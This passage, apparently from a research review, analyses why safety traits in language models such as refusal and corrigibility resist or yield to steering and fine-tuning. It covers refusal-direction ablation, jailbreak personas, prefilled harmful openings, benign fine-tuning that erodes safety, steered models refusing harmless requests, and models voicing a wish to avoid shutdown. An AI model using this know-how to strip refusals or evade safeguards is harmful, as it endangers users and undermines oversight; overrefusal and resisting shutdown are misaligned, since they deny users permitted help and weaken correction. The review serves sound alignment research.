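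The clearest asymmetry in a desirable direction came from BBQ questions that asked who did something bad when the text gave no evidence either way. The models blamed the low-income person 68 percent of the time. A cue toward the high-income person lowered this to 49 percent. A cue toward the low-income person raised it only to 71 percent, although the average baseline left room for a rise of 32 points. In log-odds, the fall was 0.79 and the rise was 0.14.

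So the stereotype was easier to weaken than to strengthen. Backfires may have contributed, since a model that shows less of the stereotype when a cue endorses it would lower the average increase. The figures are also log-odds of averages over several models, some of which could have been close to the ceiling.

### From moral choices to safety traits

Asymmetry can therefore appear without a ceiling, and it can favour the better direction. So when corrigibility or refusal is asymmetric, researchers can't assume that the trait is at a ceiling or that models are generally easier to steer toward unsafe behaviour.

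The rates probably don't carry over to safety traits. Developers train models directly to refuse harmful requests, but few are likely to train them on whether to save left-handed people first. Safety traits also seldom start near 50 percent, and the problem of unequal cues is worse for them. An instruction to accept correction looks routine, but an instruction to resist it may look like an attack, so a model could respond differently to the two for reasons unrelated to how strong the trait is.

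Evidence on traits closer to safety is mixed. *PERSONA* (2026), which steers activations, reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct strongly resisted steering toward self-interest, the unsafe direction, and that this steering hardly raised its rate of unsafe answers. The paper distinguishes this resistance from the ceiling on traits such as dependability, which the model already showed.

A prompt can also make a model refuse some requests more often and others less often. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models given a persona were initially more likely to follow harmful requests and to refuse harmless ones. A test that reported a single refusal rate could miss both changes. As the conversation went on, the models' handling of harmful requests drifted back toward how they behaved without a persona.

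### Safety judges with fixed standards

Many safety tests rely on model judges, which are supposed to apply whatever definition of "unsafe" the tester gives them. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 judges do this, using two variants of a standard policy. The first declared every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe. The second was stricter throughout and treated even neutral information on a sensitive topic as unsafe.

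Under the new definitions, the judges should have changed more than 15 percent of their verdicts on 779 prompts in four languages, but they changed about 5 percent on average. A ceiling can't explain this, because about 60 percent of the prompts were safe under the original policy, so many verdicts could still have become stricter. The judges therefore also changed too few verdicts when the definitions required more caution.

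The researchers then removed any mention of safety and asked the judges to sort the same prompts into "category 1" and "category 2" under equivalent rules. The judges changed their verdicts more than twice as readily, though still less than the definitions required. In another control, the researchers declared only ball sports unsafe, and most judges applied this rule to texts about sport almost perfectly. Both results suggest that the difficulty comes from what the judges learned about safety in training rather than from a general failure to follow definitions.

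The relabelling also simplified the instructions, which may explain some of the improvement. The safety version asked the judge to work out how severe the content was and then apply a rule about severity, while the category version stated directly which content belonged where. More movement also did not always make the judges more accurate. Accuracy under the first variant rose from 57.5 to 68.1 percent, but under the stricter one it rose only from 54.1 to 55.9, and when the judges also saw a model's reply to each prompt it fell from 68.4 to 49.4.

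Alloula and colleagues cite earlier work on only four judges, some of which did adapt when a strict definition became lenient. Their own experiment did not compare equally large policy shifts toward strictness and leniency, so it shows that judges resist steering but not which direction is harder.

### Assistants that are hard to make brief

Because all these judges were already trained, the experiment can't isolate the effect of training. Han (2026) tested this effect in *Boundary Suppression Asymmetry in Post-trained Assistants* by training three versions of the same small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on the same user messages but different model answers. One version learned to answer proportionately, one to avoid saying too little, and one to give only the minimum.

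Han then told each version to cover the request without going beyond it. Across 50 Chinese questions, the version trained against saying too little averaged 40.4 characters, compared with 22.2 for the proportionate one and 27.3 for the minimal one. Telling the models not to add unrequested help produced a smaller gap, 28.6 against 24.1 characters, which could be due to chance. In a check on a 7-billion-parameter model, the averages over several such instructions were 81.7 against 33.1 characters.

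The larger model also had trouble stopping once the question was answered. Han supplied the beginning of a reply that already answered the question and counted how often the model added nothing. The version trained against saying too little added nothing in 3 of 100 cases, while the proportionate version added nothing in 49.

Length is a confound, because the answers that taught a model not to say too little were also longer. Han argues that a habit of writing more should shrink when the user asks for brevity. But the main comparison reports lengths only with such requests, so it doesn't show how much of the original gap in length the requests closed. The training data was also narrow, with 240 examples built from 12 cases.

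Further training reversed the effect much more easily than prompting did, so a model that resists a prompt may not resist training. When Han trained the expansive version to prefer minimal answers, its replies to the same kind of instruction fell from 40.4 characters to 13.0, though the second figure comes from only 12 questions.

Both the judges and Han's assistants resisted prompts that pushed them away from what they had learned. By contrast, Anderson and colleagues found that steering vectors easily moved models away from their trained behaviour on corrigibility. One possible reason is that a model can detect an instruction and give it less weight, while a vector changes the activations directly. Testing this would require steering the same trait in the same model with both methods, from a baseline where the trait can both increase and decrease.

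## What the model's internals suggest about the asymmetry

Steering scores measure how far a trait moves, but not how post-training holds it in place. Studies of models' internals suggest three possibilities. Post-training may install a narrow mechanism that a small change can switch on or off. It may teach the model to play a character but fix that character only loosely. Or it may bring the trait close to its best level, so that almost any disturbance makes it worse. These possibilities can overlap, and most of the evidence concerns refusal.

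### Refusal as a narrow gate

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) examined 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each one, the researchers found a single direction in the activations that largely controlled refusal. They computed it by taking the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Removing this direction made the models comply with harmful requests they normally refused, while adding it made them refuse harmless requests too. For example, with the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

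Steering should be able to weaken or strengthen a gate like this, if the test can register both changes. A yes-or-no score can show weakening only on requests the model already refuses, and strengthening only on requests it answers, so the asymmetry would depend on which requests the tester chose.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) chose 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests so that each unsteered model refused exactly half of each kind, which meant refusal could rise or fall. They built 11 refusal directions from different reasons for refusing, such as hate speech, missing information or a request beyond the model's abilities. Most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6, yet adding any of the 11 to Gemma 2 9B raised refusal to at least 92 percent on harmful requests and 93 percent on harmless ones. Vectors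 built from random internal features had much weaker effects.

Joad and colleagues chose the steering strength partly to reach 90 percent refusal, so the size of the rise is not a finding. But the rise does show that refusal can move a long way in the nominally safe direction. The steered model also refused nearly everything, a drawback that a test using only harmful requests would miss.

Removing refusal was less uniform. Erasing any one of the 11 directions from Gemma reversed at most 14 percent of its refusals of harmful requests, while erasing a direction drawn from all 11 kinds reversed 81 percent. For the individual directions, refusal was easier to add than to remove, although the two interventions were not matched in strength. This result is hard to reconcile with another finding in the same paper, that erasing a safety-related direction made safety refusals collapse. *The Geometry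 of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that refusal depends on more than a single direction, though still on a small number of dimensions, with regions of activation space spanning up to five.

With its refusal direction removed, Llama 2 70B gave harmful answers to 63 percent of test requests when it had no system prompt, but to only 4 percent with its default one. The system prompt made little difference in Qwen models. In Llama 2, at least, something besides that direction can support refusal.

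### Recognising harm and refusing

A model could lose its refusal mechanism and still recognise harmful requests. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* compared activations at two points in the prompt. At the last word of the user's instruction, the activations clustered by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn, they clustered by whether the model would refuse.

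The researchers then asked the model, after each harmless request, whether the request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", which they took as evidence that the model's judgement had not changed. But "No" is also a refusal-like word, and the refusal direction may just make such words more likely. The test is therefore better evidence that the harmfulness direction changes the judgement than that the refusal direction does not. *HARC* (2026) also treats the two directions as separable, and trains models so that they move together.

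If a gate controls refusal, steering for an unrelated trait should affect safety to the extent that its vector overlaps with the gate. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* supports this in six models. In Qwen 14B, steering toward "self-awareness" raised the success rate of harmful requests from 4 to 42 percent. Removing the part of a vector that overlapped with the refusal direction consistently reduced these effects on safety. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) found that removing one component preserved safety and kept the intended steering effect.

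### Why the first words matter

The gate may also be narrow in time. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. They call this shallow safety alignment. To measure it, they compared each post-trained model with its base model on the same harmful answers, token by token. Write $\pi_a$ for the probabilities from the post-trained model and $\pi_b$ for those from the base model. The difference at position $t$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over every possible next token $w$:

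$$D_t = \sum_w \pi_a(w \mid x, y_{<t}) \ln \frac{\pi_a(w \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_b(w \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $x$ is the request and $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. In both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the difference was much larger over the first few tokens than later.

A second experiment tested the effect of those tokens on base models, which have no safety training. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of 330 harmful requests, but to only 2.1 percent when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same opening reduced the rate for Gemma's base model from 85.4 to 1.0 percent. Both models had already learned in pretraining how to continue a refusal, so safety training only needed to make them start one.

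Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why training would lead to this shortcut. People who write example answers rarely write ones that begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful beginning that it could learn to recover from.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation of shallow alignment that is based on the size of the training updates. If the model assigns probability $q$ to the correct next token, the training loss is $-\ln q$, and its derivative with respect to that token's logit is $q-1$. An unlikely first token of a refusal, with $q = 0.05$, gives a training signal of size 0.95. If the later tokens are then easy to predict, with $q = 0.99$, each gives a signal of only 0.01.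 *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes shallow alignment to a training signal that fades along the answer.

The proof by Lyu and colleagues assumes that later tokens are nearly certain. In the two Llama base models they measured, token probabilities rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around 0.5. That is high for ordinary prose, where many wordings are possible, but it still leaves a signal of about 0.5. The mechanism probably contributes to shallow alignment, but less strongly than the proof implies. Lyu and colleagues also argue that depth is only part of the problem, because a model tends to continue whatever it has begun at any point in an answer.

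The depth can also change with the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers. A staged training schedule roughly tripled the total suppression compared with standard preference training. At token positions 20 to 100, well past the opening, it raised the average suppression from 3.3 to 9.0.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) poses the most serious challenge to the word "shallow". Zhang and colleagues confirmed that refusal fades once an answer is under way. When an answer already began with 25 tokens of harmful text, refusal rates in several models fell from nearly 100 percent to below 10 percent. But the models' activations still carried information about the harm. The researchers interrupted answers partway through with the marker that normally opens the assistant's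 turn, and trained a simple classifier on the activations at that marker. The classifier distinguished harmful from harmless conversations with more than 99.5 percent accuracy.

Inserting the marker also made many models refuse, so the models could use the information the classifier found. This matters because a classifier can find information that a model never uses. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate recovered to over 95 percent even after 500 tokens of harmful text. The learned response to harm may therefore be tied to the start of a turn, while the recognition of harm lasts throughout.

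It is unclear how far this applies to corrigibility. A two-option question takes a one-letter answer, so it tests only the first token, where Qi and colleagues found the largest changes from safety training. A model could score near the ceiling on such questions and still argue against correction further into a written reply. But "A" and "B" are not refusal openings, and nobody has shown that corrigibility training has its largest effects on them.

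### A loosely held character

Refusal may also depend on which character the model is playing. Lu and colleagues had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, and recorded the average activations for each. The main direction along which the roles differed ran from fantastical characters, such as ghosts and bards, to assistant-like ones, such as reviewers and consultants. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the most extreme roles, the default assistant was 0.03 from one end. On the next nine directions, it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end.

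Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average across the roles. At least part of this axis seems to exist before post-training, because base models steered toward the assistant end more often described themselves as therapists, consultants or other helpful people. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training moves a model to one region of this space but "only loosely tethers" it there.

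On this account, steering toward the assistant should have little effect on a model that is already in its default character, and much more on one that a prompt has moved out of it. Lu and colleagues tested the second case using jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) that assign a harmful persona. Without steering, 65.3 to 88.5 percent of answers were harmful, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent for the same kinds of question without a jailbreak. Steering toward the assistant significantly lowered the share of harmful answers, while steering away raised it only slightly.

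The asymmetry therefore favoured the safe direction. That fits the persona account, but a ceiling on harmful answers would produce the same result, because the harmful share could fall by 65 to 89 points but rise by only 12 to 35. A fairer test would also steer the models without a jailbreak and compare the shifts in log-odds.

Limiting the drift gives more direct evidence that a change of character causes some of the harm. Lu and colleagues used a method called activation capping. For a unit vector $v$ along the axis, an activation $h$ and a threshold $\tau$, it sets

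$$h' = h - v \cdot \min(v \cdot h - \tau,\; 0)$$

The formula returns the activation to the threshold if it has drifted below, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. With the threshold near the assistant's usual position, capping cut harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60 percent in Qwen and Llama without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

The models also drifted without a jailbreak. Coding conversations kept them close to the assistant, but emotional conversations and discussions of AI consciousness moved them away. The latest user message predicted the model's position on the axis with an $R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.77.

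Because of this dependence on the latest message, ordinary requests can evidently restore the assistant character as well as displace it, which complicates the idea of a loose tether. In one conversation, Qwen began as an insider-trading broker, then returned to the assistant's range after the user asked several practical questions. It refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs, although it had answered the earlier ones.

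Leaving the assistant character is also different from becoming unsafe. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Across roles, a model's position on the axis correlated with later harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for only about 15 to 27 percent of the variation. The assistant is at the edge only relative to the 275 roles the researchers chose, so the model may still have room to move further.

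Researchers could test this account by steering a model toward incorrigibility. If incorrigible answers come from other characters, the steering should also move the model away from the assistant and weaken traits such as refusal. In Qwen, the trait "flexible" lies toward the assistant end of the axis and "subversive" toward the other. This is suggestive, but Lu and colleagues did not test whether the model would accept correction.

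### A trait near its best level

A third way to get an asymmetry needs neither a gate nor a character. If post-training has already tuned a model to be as safe as it can be, there are many ways to make it worse and few to make it better. Write $T(\delta)$ for the log-odds of the safe answer after a small disturbance $\delta$ to the activations. Then

$$T(\delta) \approx T(0) + g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

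where $g$ is the slope and the matrix $H$ describes the curvature. At a peak, the slope is zero and the curvature is nowhere positive, so adding a vector and subtracting it can both lower the trait, and neither can raise it. Away from a peak, the slope dominates for small disturbances, and the two have opposite effects.

Measuring both directions separates the two parts:

$$\text{slope part} = \frac{T(\delta) - T(-\delta)}{2}, \qquad \text{curvature part} = \frac{T(\delta) + T(-\delta)}{2} - T(0)$$

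The curvature depends on whether scores are measured in log-odds or probabilities. From a baseline probability of 0.95, equal pushes up and down of 1.5 in log-odds have no curvature part in log-odds, but they have a curvature part of −0.05 in probabilities. A test in raw scores could therefore mistake a ceiling for a peak.

Raj's ratings of refusal in written answers look somewhat like a peak, because steering in either direction lowered them. The slope part is 0.13 and the curvature part is −0.24, but these figures come from only 24 prompts, rated on a capped scale, and the steering strengths were not matched.

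*Making Your LLMs More Objective* (Cao, 2026) offers broader evidence by testing how 15 character traits in the system prompt affect refusal. These included adversarial roles such as an "edgy hacker", ordinary jobs such as a paediatrician, and personality traits such as curiosity. For three models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters, Cao found the axis that best separated harmful from harmless requests and measured how each trait moved the harmful ones along it. Most traits moved them toward the harmless side. Some traits also made models refuse harmless requests more often, so such disturbances could blur the distinction by shifting either kind of request toward the other.

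These results fit a model tuned near its best point, but a ceiling explains part of them. On one set of direct malicious requests, Gemma refused 99 percent without a trait. The traits changed that rate by 13.7 points on average, and nearly all of the change must have been downward because the rate could rise by only one point. On a set of jailbreak prompts, where Gemma's baseline was 55.5 percent, the average trait reversed 20.9 percent of decisions but changed the overall rate by only 10.4 points. About a quarter of the reversals therefore went against the trait's main effect. On the malicious requests, where the refusal rate could barely rise, under 1 percent of reversals did.

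The traits were also not a neutral sample of disturbances, because some of them push toward compliance. One instruction described the model as "an unfiltered AI with no restrictions", and another described it as "always eager to please". An ordinary slope can explain the effects of instructions like these.

Cao's remedy suggests that the models had not reached their best trade-off between refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones. Training them to keep the same internal response with or without a trait raised Gemma's refusal of harmful requests from 77 to 92 percent, while its refusal of harmless ones fell from 25 to 24 percent. A model already at its best trade-off could not have improved on both measures. Llama and Qwen also refused more harmful requests, with only small increases in refusals of harmless ones.

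The near-peak account also faces a theoretical objection, because developers reward a combination of safety and helpfulness, not refusal alone. A model trained to the best combination can still have plenty of room to refuse more, as it did when Joad and colleagues' steering increased refusal. The near-peak account is therefore more plausible for a model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones than for its overall tendency to refuse.

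### What random disturbances can show

If a model were at a peak of safety, with lower safety in every direction, random disturbances would make it less safe too. Raj's random control vectors had almost no average effect, but this doesn't rule out a peak, because the averages combined upward and downward steering and would hide a drop that occurred in both.

Even a properly separated result might show little if safety depends on just a few directions, because random vectors will mostly miss them whether or not the model is at a peak. In an activation space with 4,096 dimensions, a random vector has on average only 0.1 percent of its squared length in any given four dimensions.

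Cao's shifts were much less random, with four dimensions accounting for 77 to 79 percent of the variation among them. With at most 15 traits, the four leading dimensions would account for at least 29 percent of the variation even if it were spread evenly, so the concentration is real but less extreme than it sounds. It also fits all three accounts, because the four dimensions could contain a gate, the difference between characters, or the steepest sides of a peak.

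*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) comes closer to measuring the shape of a peak. It calculates the curvature of a behaviour's training-style loss as the steering vector changes, then keeps only the component of an ordinary steering vector that lies along the most sharply curved directions. Steering with this component moved most cases the wrong way in all 36 combinations of model, task and layer. The share ranged from 53 to 100 percent, so some of the reversals were barely above chance. High curvature also does not establish a peak, because the model would be on a slope if subtracting the same component improved the behaviour.

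Disturbances can also make models safer. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) tested a method that adds a trait vector during further training to stop the model from learning that trait. Using a hallucination vector lowered the success rate of harmful requests by 39 to 85 points in three models. A sycophancy vector had small effects that varied in direction. These results provide little evidence about whether aligned models sit at a safety peak, because the comparison models had already undergone further training. In the model with the 85-point drop, at least 85 percent of harmful requests must have succeeded without the vector.

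*Steering Externalities* (2026) shows that the accounts can combine. Vectors learned from harmless data, for purposes such as formatting output, made jailbreaks more successful. The vectors made the model less likely to begin its response with a refusal, as the gate account predicts, and moved harmful prompts closer to harmless ones, as Cao found with character traits.

Research on model parameters suggests that the peak is a flat region with steep edges. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes a "safety basin", a connected set of parameter values around the trained model within which attacks rarely succeed. Safety collapses abruptly at the basin's boundary. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) cites the finding that random changes inside the basin leave safety intact. According to *AsFT* (2025), the basin is long in one direction and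 narrow in another, so a model stays safe under large changes along the line from its unaligned to its aligned version, but not under similarly large changes in a harmful direction.

The basin may look flat only because of a floor effect. The attack success rate can't fall below zero, so the model could become more or less safe inside the basin without changing the score. Measuring the log-odds of refusal at each point would show whether the basin is really flat.

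### An experiment to tell them apart

The most useful single experiment would add and subtract four kinds of vector in the same model at matched strengths: one for the trait, one for the Assistant Axis, one for the refusal gate or its equivalent, and a large set of unrelated vectors. For each question, the researcher would calculate the slope and curvature parts of the effect in log-odds. Repeating the test after removing the gate's component from every other vector would show how much of their effect passes through the gate.

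| Account | Trait vector | Assistant Axis vector | Unrelated vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow gate | Mostly slope, and weak once the gate's component is gone | Affects the trait only through the gate | Little effect once the gate's component is gone |
| Loosely held character | Also moves the model along the Assistant Axis | Moves several safety traits together, even without the gate's component | Little effect unless they overlap with the axis |
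| Near a peak | Little slope, negative curvature | Little slope, negative curvature | Many lower the trait in both directions |

The steering strengths would have to be small. Doubling a small strength should double an effect that comes from the slope and quadruple one that comes from curvature. Strong steering can damage the model and pull its answers toward 50:50, which also looks like negative curvature when the baseline is high. Including questions that the model usually answers unsafely helps to detect this damage, because it would make those answers look safer.

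Comparing the effects of steering up and down can't replace such an experiment, because all three accounts predict an asymmetry in a model that already scores near the top. The comparison also doesn't measure how firmly a model holds a trait. Suppose two models both start with log-odds of 4 for the safe answer, a probability of 98 percent. Steering down lowers the first model's log-odds by 0.5 and steering up raises them by 0.05, an asymmetry of ten to one, but after being steered down the model still gives the safe answer 97 percent of the time. The same steering shifts the second model's log-odds by 4 in each direction, which is symmetric, but steering down leaves it giving the safe answer only half the time.

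## Training toward safety and away from it

Researchers can also look for asymmetry by training one copy of a model toward a safety trait and another away from it, then comparing how far each moves. Many studies report that a little training removes refusal, and some recent ones report that even less restores it. Few of these studies set up the two directions so that the results are comparable.

### What a fair comparison needs

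A fair comparison uses the same amount of data, training method and number of steps in both directions. Ideally the questions are also the same and only the answers differ. Test scores also need room to rise or fall. In *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) put requests to models in an unfamiliar form, which raised the share of harmful answers by 51 to 64 percentage points in three open models. The share barely changed in Mistral 7B, probably because it was already 80 percent on ordinary requests.

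Starting points matter even more in training than in steering. Adding a steering vector gives the same push whatever the baseline, but a training update is larger when the model's prediction was more wrong. Take a toy model whose only parameter is $z$, the log-odds of the safe answer, and let $p$ be the corresponding probability. One step of supervised fine-tuning with learning rate $\eta$ changes $z$ by

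$$\Delta z_{\text{safe}} = \eta\,(1-p), \qquad \Delta z_{\text{unsafe}} = -\eta\,p$$

depending on whether the training example shows the safe or the unsafe answer. At $p = 0.98$, the unsafe example pushes 49 times as hard as the safe one. The gap appears even in log-odds, and nothing in this model resists becoming safer. Log-odds can correct for a ceiling in a steering experiment, but in a training experiment they aren't enough.

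As with steering, the best remedy is to use questions that the model answers safely about half the time. Another option is to compare a 98 percent safe model trained toward harm with a 2 percent safe model trained toward safety. However, the second model would usually have become unsafe through harmful training, which might affect how it learns.

None of the published comparisons below meets every condition, but some meet several. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained GPT-4.1 models on wrong answers to 800 trivia questions, then on right answers to the same questions with the same settings. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) did much the same with 6,000 financial questions. The two directions did not start equally far from their targets in either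 study. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) matched starting scores, but they did so to compare models with different histories moving in the same direction.

### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose that safety training is lost because of elasticity, which combines resistance and rebound. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour when developers try to align it. Rebound is its tendency to return toward that behaviour under later training, and to return faster the further alignment has moved it.

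Their theorem treats a language model as a program for compressing text, because a model that predicts a text well can also encode it in fewer bits. Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the much smaller alignment data and $D_3$ a still smaller set added later. Write $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ for normalised measures of how well the model compresses $D_1$ and $D_2$. As $D_3$ grows,

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|} \ll 1, \quad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|} \gg 1$$

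where $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". If the pretraining data is 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data changes on the order of 10,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but the stiffer one, which stands for the larger dataset, stretches much less.

The theorem rests on strong assumptions. It describes a model that compresses all three datasets together, but in practice developers train on them one after another, and the most recent data can have a disproportionate influence for its size. It also assumes that each dataset follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few items carry most of the weight. Ji and colleagues name this assumption as the theory's main limitation. The theorem also concerns how well the model predicts the alignment texts and does not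 directly address how often it refuses.

To test resistance, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B and saved three checkpoints along the way. They then trained each earlier checkpoint on a later one's answers (forward) and each later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers (backward). Backward training gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models, three datasets and three pairs of checkpoints. Some of the gaps were tiny, such as 0.273 backward and 0.281 forward for one pair of Llama 2 7B checkpoints on safety data.

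This design matches the distance well because each comparison is between the same two checkpoints. But the two runs have different target answers, and some answers are easier to predict than others. If the earlier checkpoint gave more predictable answers, training on them would produce a lower loss even in a model with no tendency to go back.

In the rebound experiments, Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models given more of the first kind of training started the second stage with higher scores, but they dropped faster and ended up lower. The faster drop alone would be weak evidence, since a model that starts higher has further to fall and, as in the toy model, receives larger updates. Ending up lower is stronger evidence, because rescaling can't reverse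 the order of two scores.

The initial drop was also faster in larger models (among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in models with more pretraining (among TinyLlama versions trained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens). Both trends fit the theory, but the evidence is limited to three sizes of one model family and three stages of one training run.

### Back toward pretraining, or toward harm?

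Elasticity predicts a return toward pretraining behaviour, which isn't always unsafe. For refusal, such a return roughly amounts to becoming less safe, since base models answer many harmful requests. But in Perez and colleagues' tests, reinforcement learning made models more likely to say they wanted to avoid being shut down, so a return toward pretraining would make them safer in that respect. Elasticity should also help to repair a model that someone has deliberately trained to be harmful.

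Huang and colleagues trained some base models toward safe answers and others toward broadly harmful ones, then reversed the training. They used base models so that earlier safety training would not confuse the result. Both kinds went back quickly, so trained-in harm can be as unstable as trained-in safety. The harmful models lost most of their bad behaviour after only a few steps of benign training.

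Their theory splits the effect of fine-tuning into a "driving force" from the new data and a "rebound force" from the model's current state. In the simplest case, with just two possible answers, the change in the share of safe answers is proportional to

$$p(1-p)\,\big[(1-2p) \pm 1\big]$$

The $\pm 1$ is the driving force, positive for safe data and negative for unsafe data, and $1-2p$ is the rebound force. At $p = 0.98$ the bracket is 0.04 for safe data and −1.96 for unsafe data, the same ratio of 49 as in the toy model. At $p = 0.02$ it is 1.96 for safe data and −0.04 for unsafe data. In this simple case the rebound is toward an even split between the answers, and the formula has no term for pretraining. Much of what looks like a pull back to pretraining may therefore result from training a model whose $p$ is already near 0 or 1.

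In the full theory, the rebound also depends on how varied the aligned answers are. Huang and colleagues trained models on sets of refusals that ranged from a single template to many styles. Among equally safe models, those trained on narrower data lost their safety faster, even when the later training data had nothing to do with safety. These experiments test the theory's qualitative predictions, but nobody has measured the forces themselves in a model of this size.

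Neither account fits all the evidence on how the amount of safety training matters. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) made two versions of each of two post-trained models, one with 256 examples of extra safety training and one with about 10,000. None of the four versions answered any of the harmful requests in a standard test. Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned each version on 100 harmless examples from either Alpaca or Dolly, two general instruction sets. The table shows the attack success rate afterward, which is the percentage of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer.

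| Model and later data | No extra safety training | 256 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 75.4 | 85.7 | 59.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 66.9 | 71.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca | 63.6 | 72.4 | 67.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Dolly | 73.6 | 79.6 | 67.8 |

In all four rows, the models with 256 extra examples ended up less safe than those with none, as rebound predicts. But the models with 10,000 examples always ended up safer than those with 256, which a simple rebound does not predict. Both versions started at zero, so the test can't measure how much further the larger dataset had moved the model. Each figure also averages only two runs.

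Elasticity also doesn't account for a model's training history. Huang and colleagues aligned models for different lengths of time, reversed the training until their scores were close to the original baseline, and then aligned them again. Models aligned for longer the first time learned faster the second time. The same happened with harmful behaviour, so a model that seems safe after benign training can become harmful again after a few steps of harmful training.

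### Why reinforcement learning stalls near a ceiling

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns from answers someone else has chosen, while in reinforcement learning it learns from its own answers and so needs some variation among them. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes this need for variation with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how natural selection changes a trait's average in a population.

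Give each answer a trait score $s$, such as 1 if it is safe and 0 if not. Let $\omega$ be the factor by which a training step changes that answer's probability. The change in the average trait level $T$ is then

$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

The second term covers traits whose score for a given answer can change during training, such as a pattern in the activations. It is zero for a trait that depends only on the text, because a safe answer stays safe whichever version of the model wrote it. For such a trait, only the covariance between the trait and the change in probability remains. The reward enters only through $\omega$, so the trait rises if the answers that show it tend to gain probability, whatever the reason.

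If every answer is safe, $s$ never varies and the covariance is zero. Soubki and colleagues make the equivalent point about the floor, where a trait that no answer shows cannot increase or decrease. For a yes-or-no trait that a share $p$ of answers show,

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s) = p(1-p)\,(\bar\omega_1 - \bar\omega_0)$$

where $\bar\omega_1$ and $\bar\omega_0$ are the average factors for answers with and without the trait.

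Suppose one training step multiplies the odds of a safe answer by 1.5. If 50 percent of answers were safe before the step, 60 percent are safe after it. The first column of results below gives the gain from other starting points.

| Safe answers at the start | Gain in percentage points | Groups of eight with all answers alike |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.0 | 1% |
| 90% | 3.1 | 43% |
| 98% | 0.7 | 85% |
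| 99.9% | 0.03 | 99% |

The shrinking gain is an ordinary ceiling effect, since each step is the same size in log-odds. The last column reflects a separate problem that changing the scale would not remove. In GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that Soubki and colleagues studied, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If the reward depends only on safety and all the answers are safe, they get the same score and the model learns nothing from that prompt. When 98 percent of answers are safe, this happens in 85 percent of groups of eight. Further training on prompts where a model already behaves well can therefore barely strengthen the trait.

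Rewarding unsafe answers would also work slowly at first, because the model rarely writes any. But each unsafe answer that training reinforces makes further ones more likely, so training away from safety speeds up, while training toward safety slows down. Supervised fine-tuning on harmful answers avoids the initial delay because the data supplies those answers.

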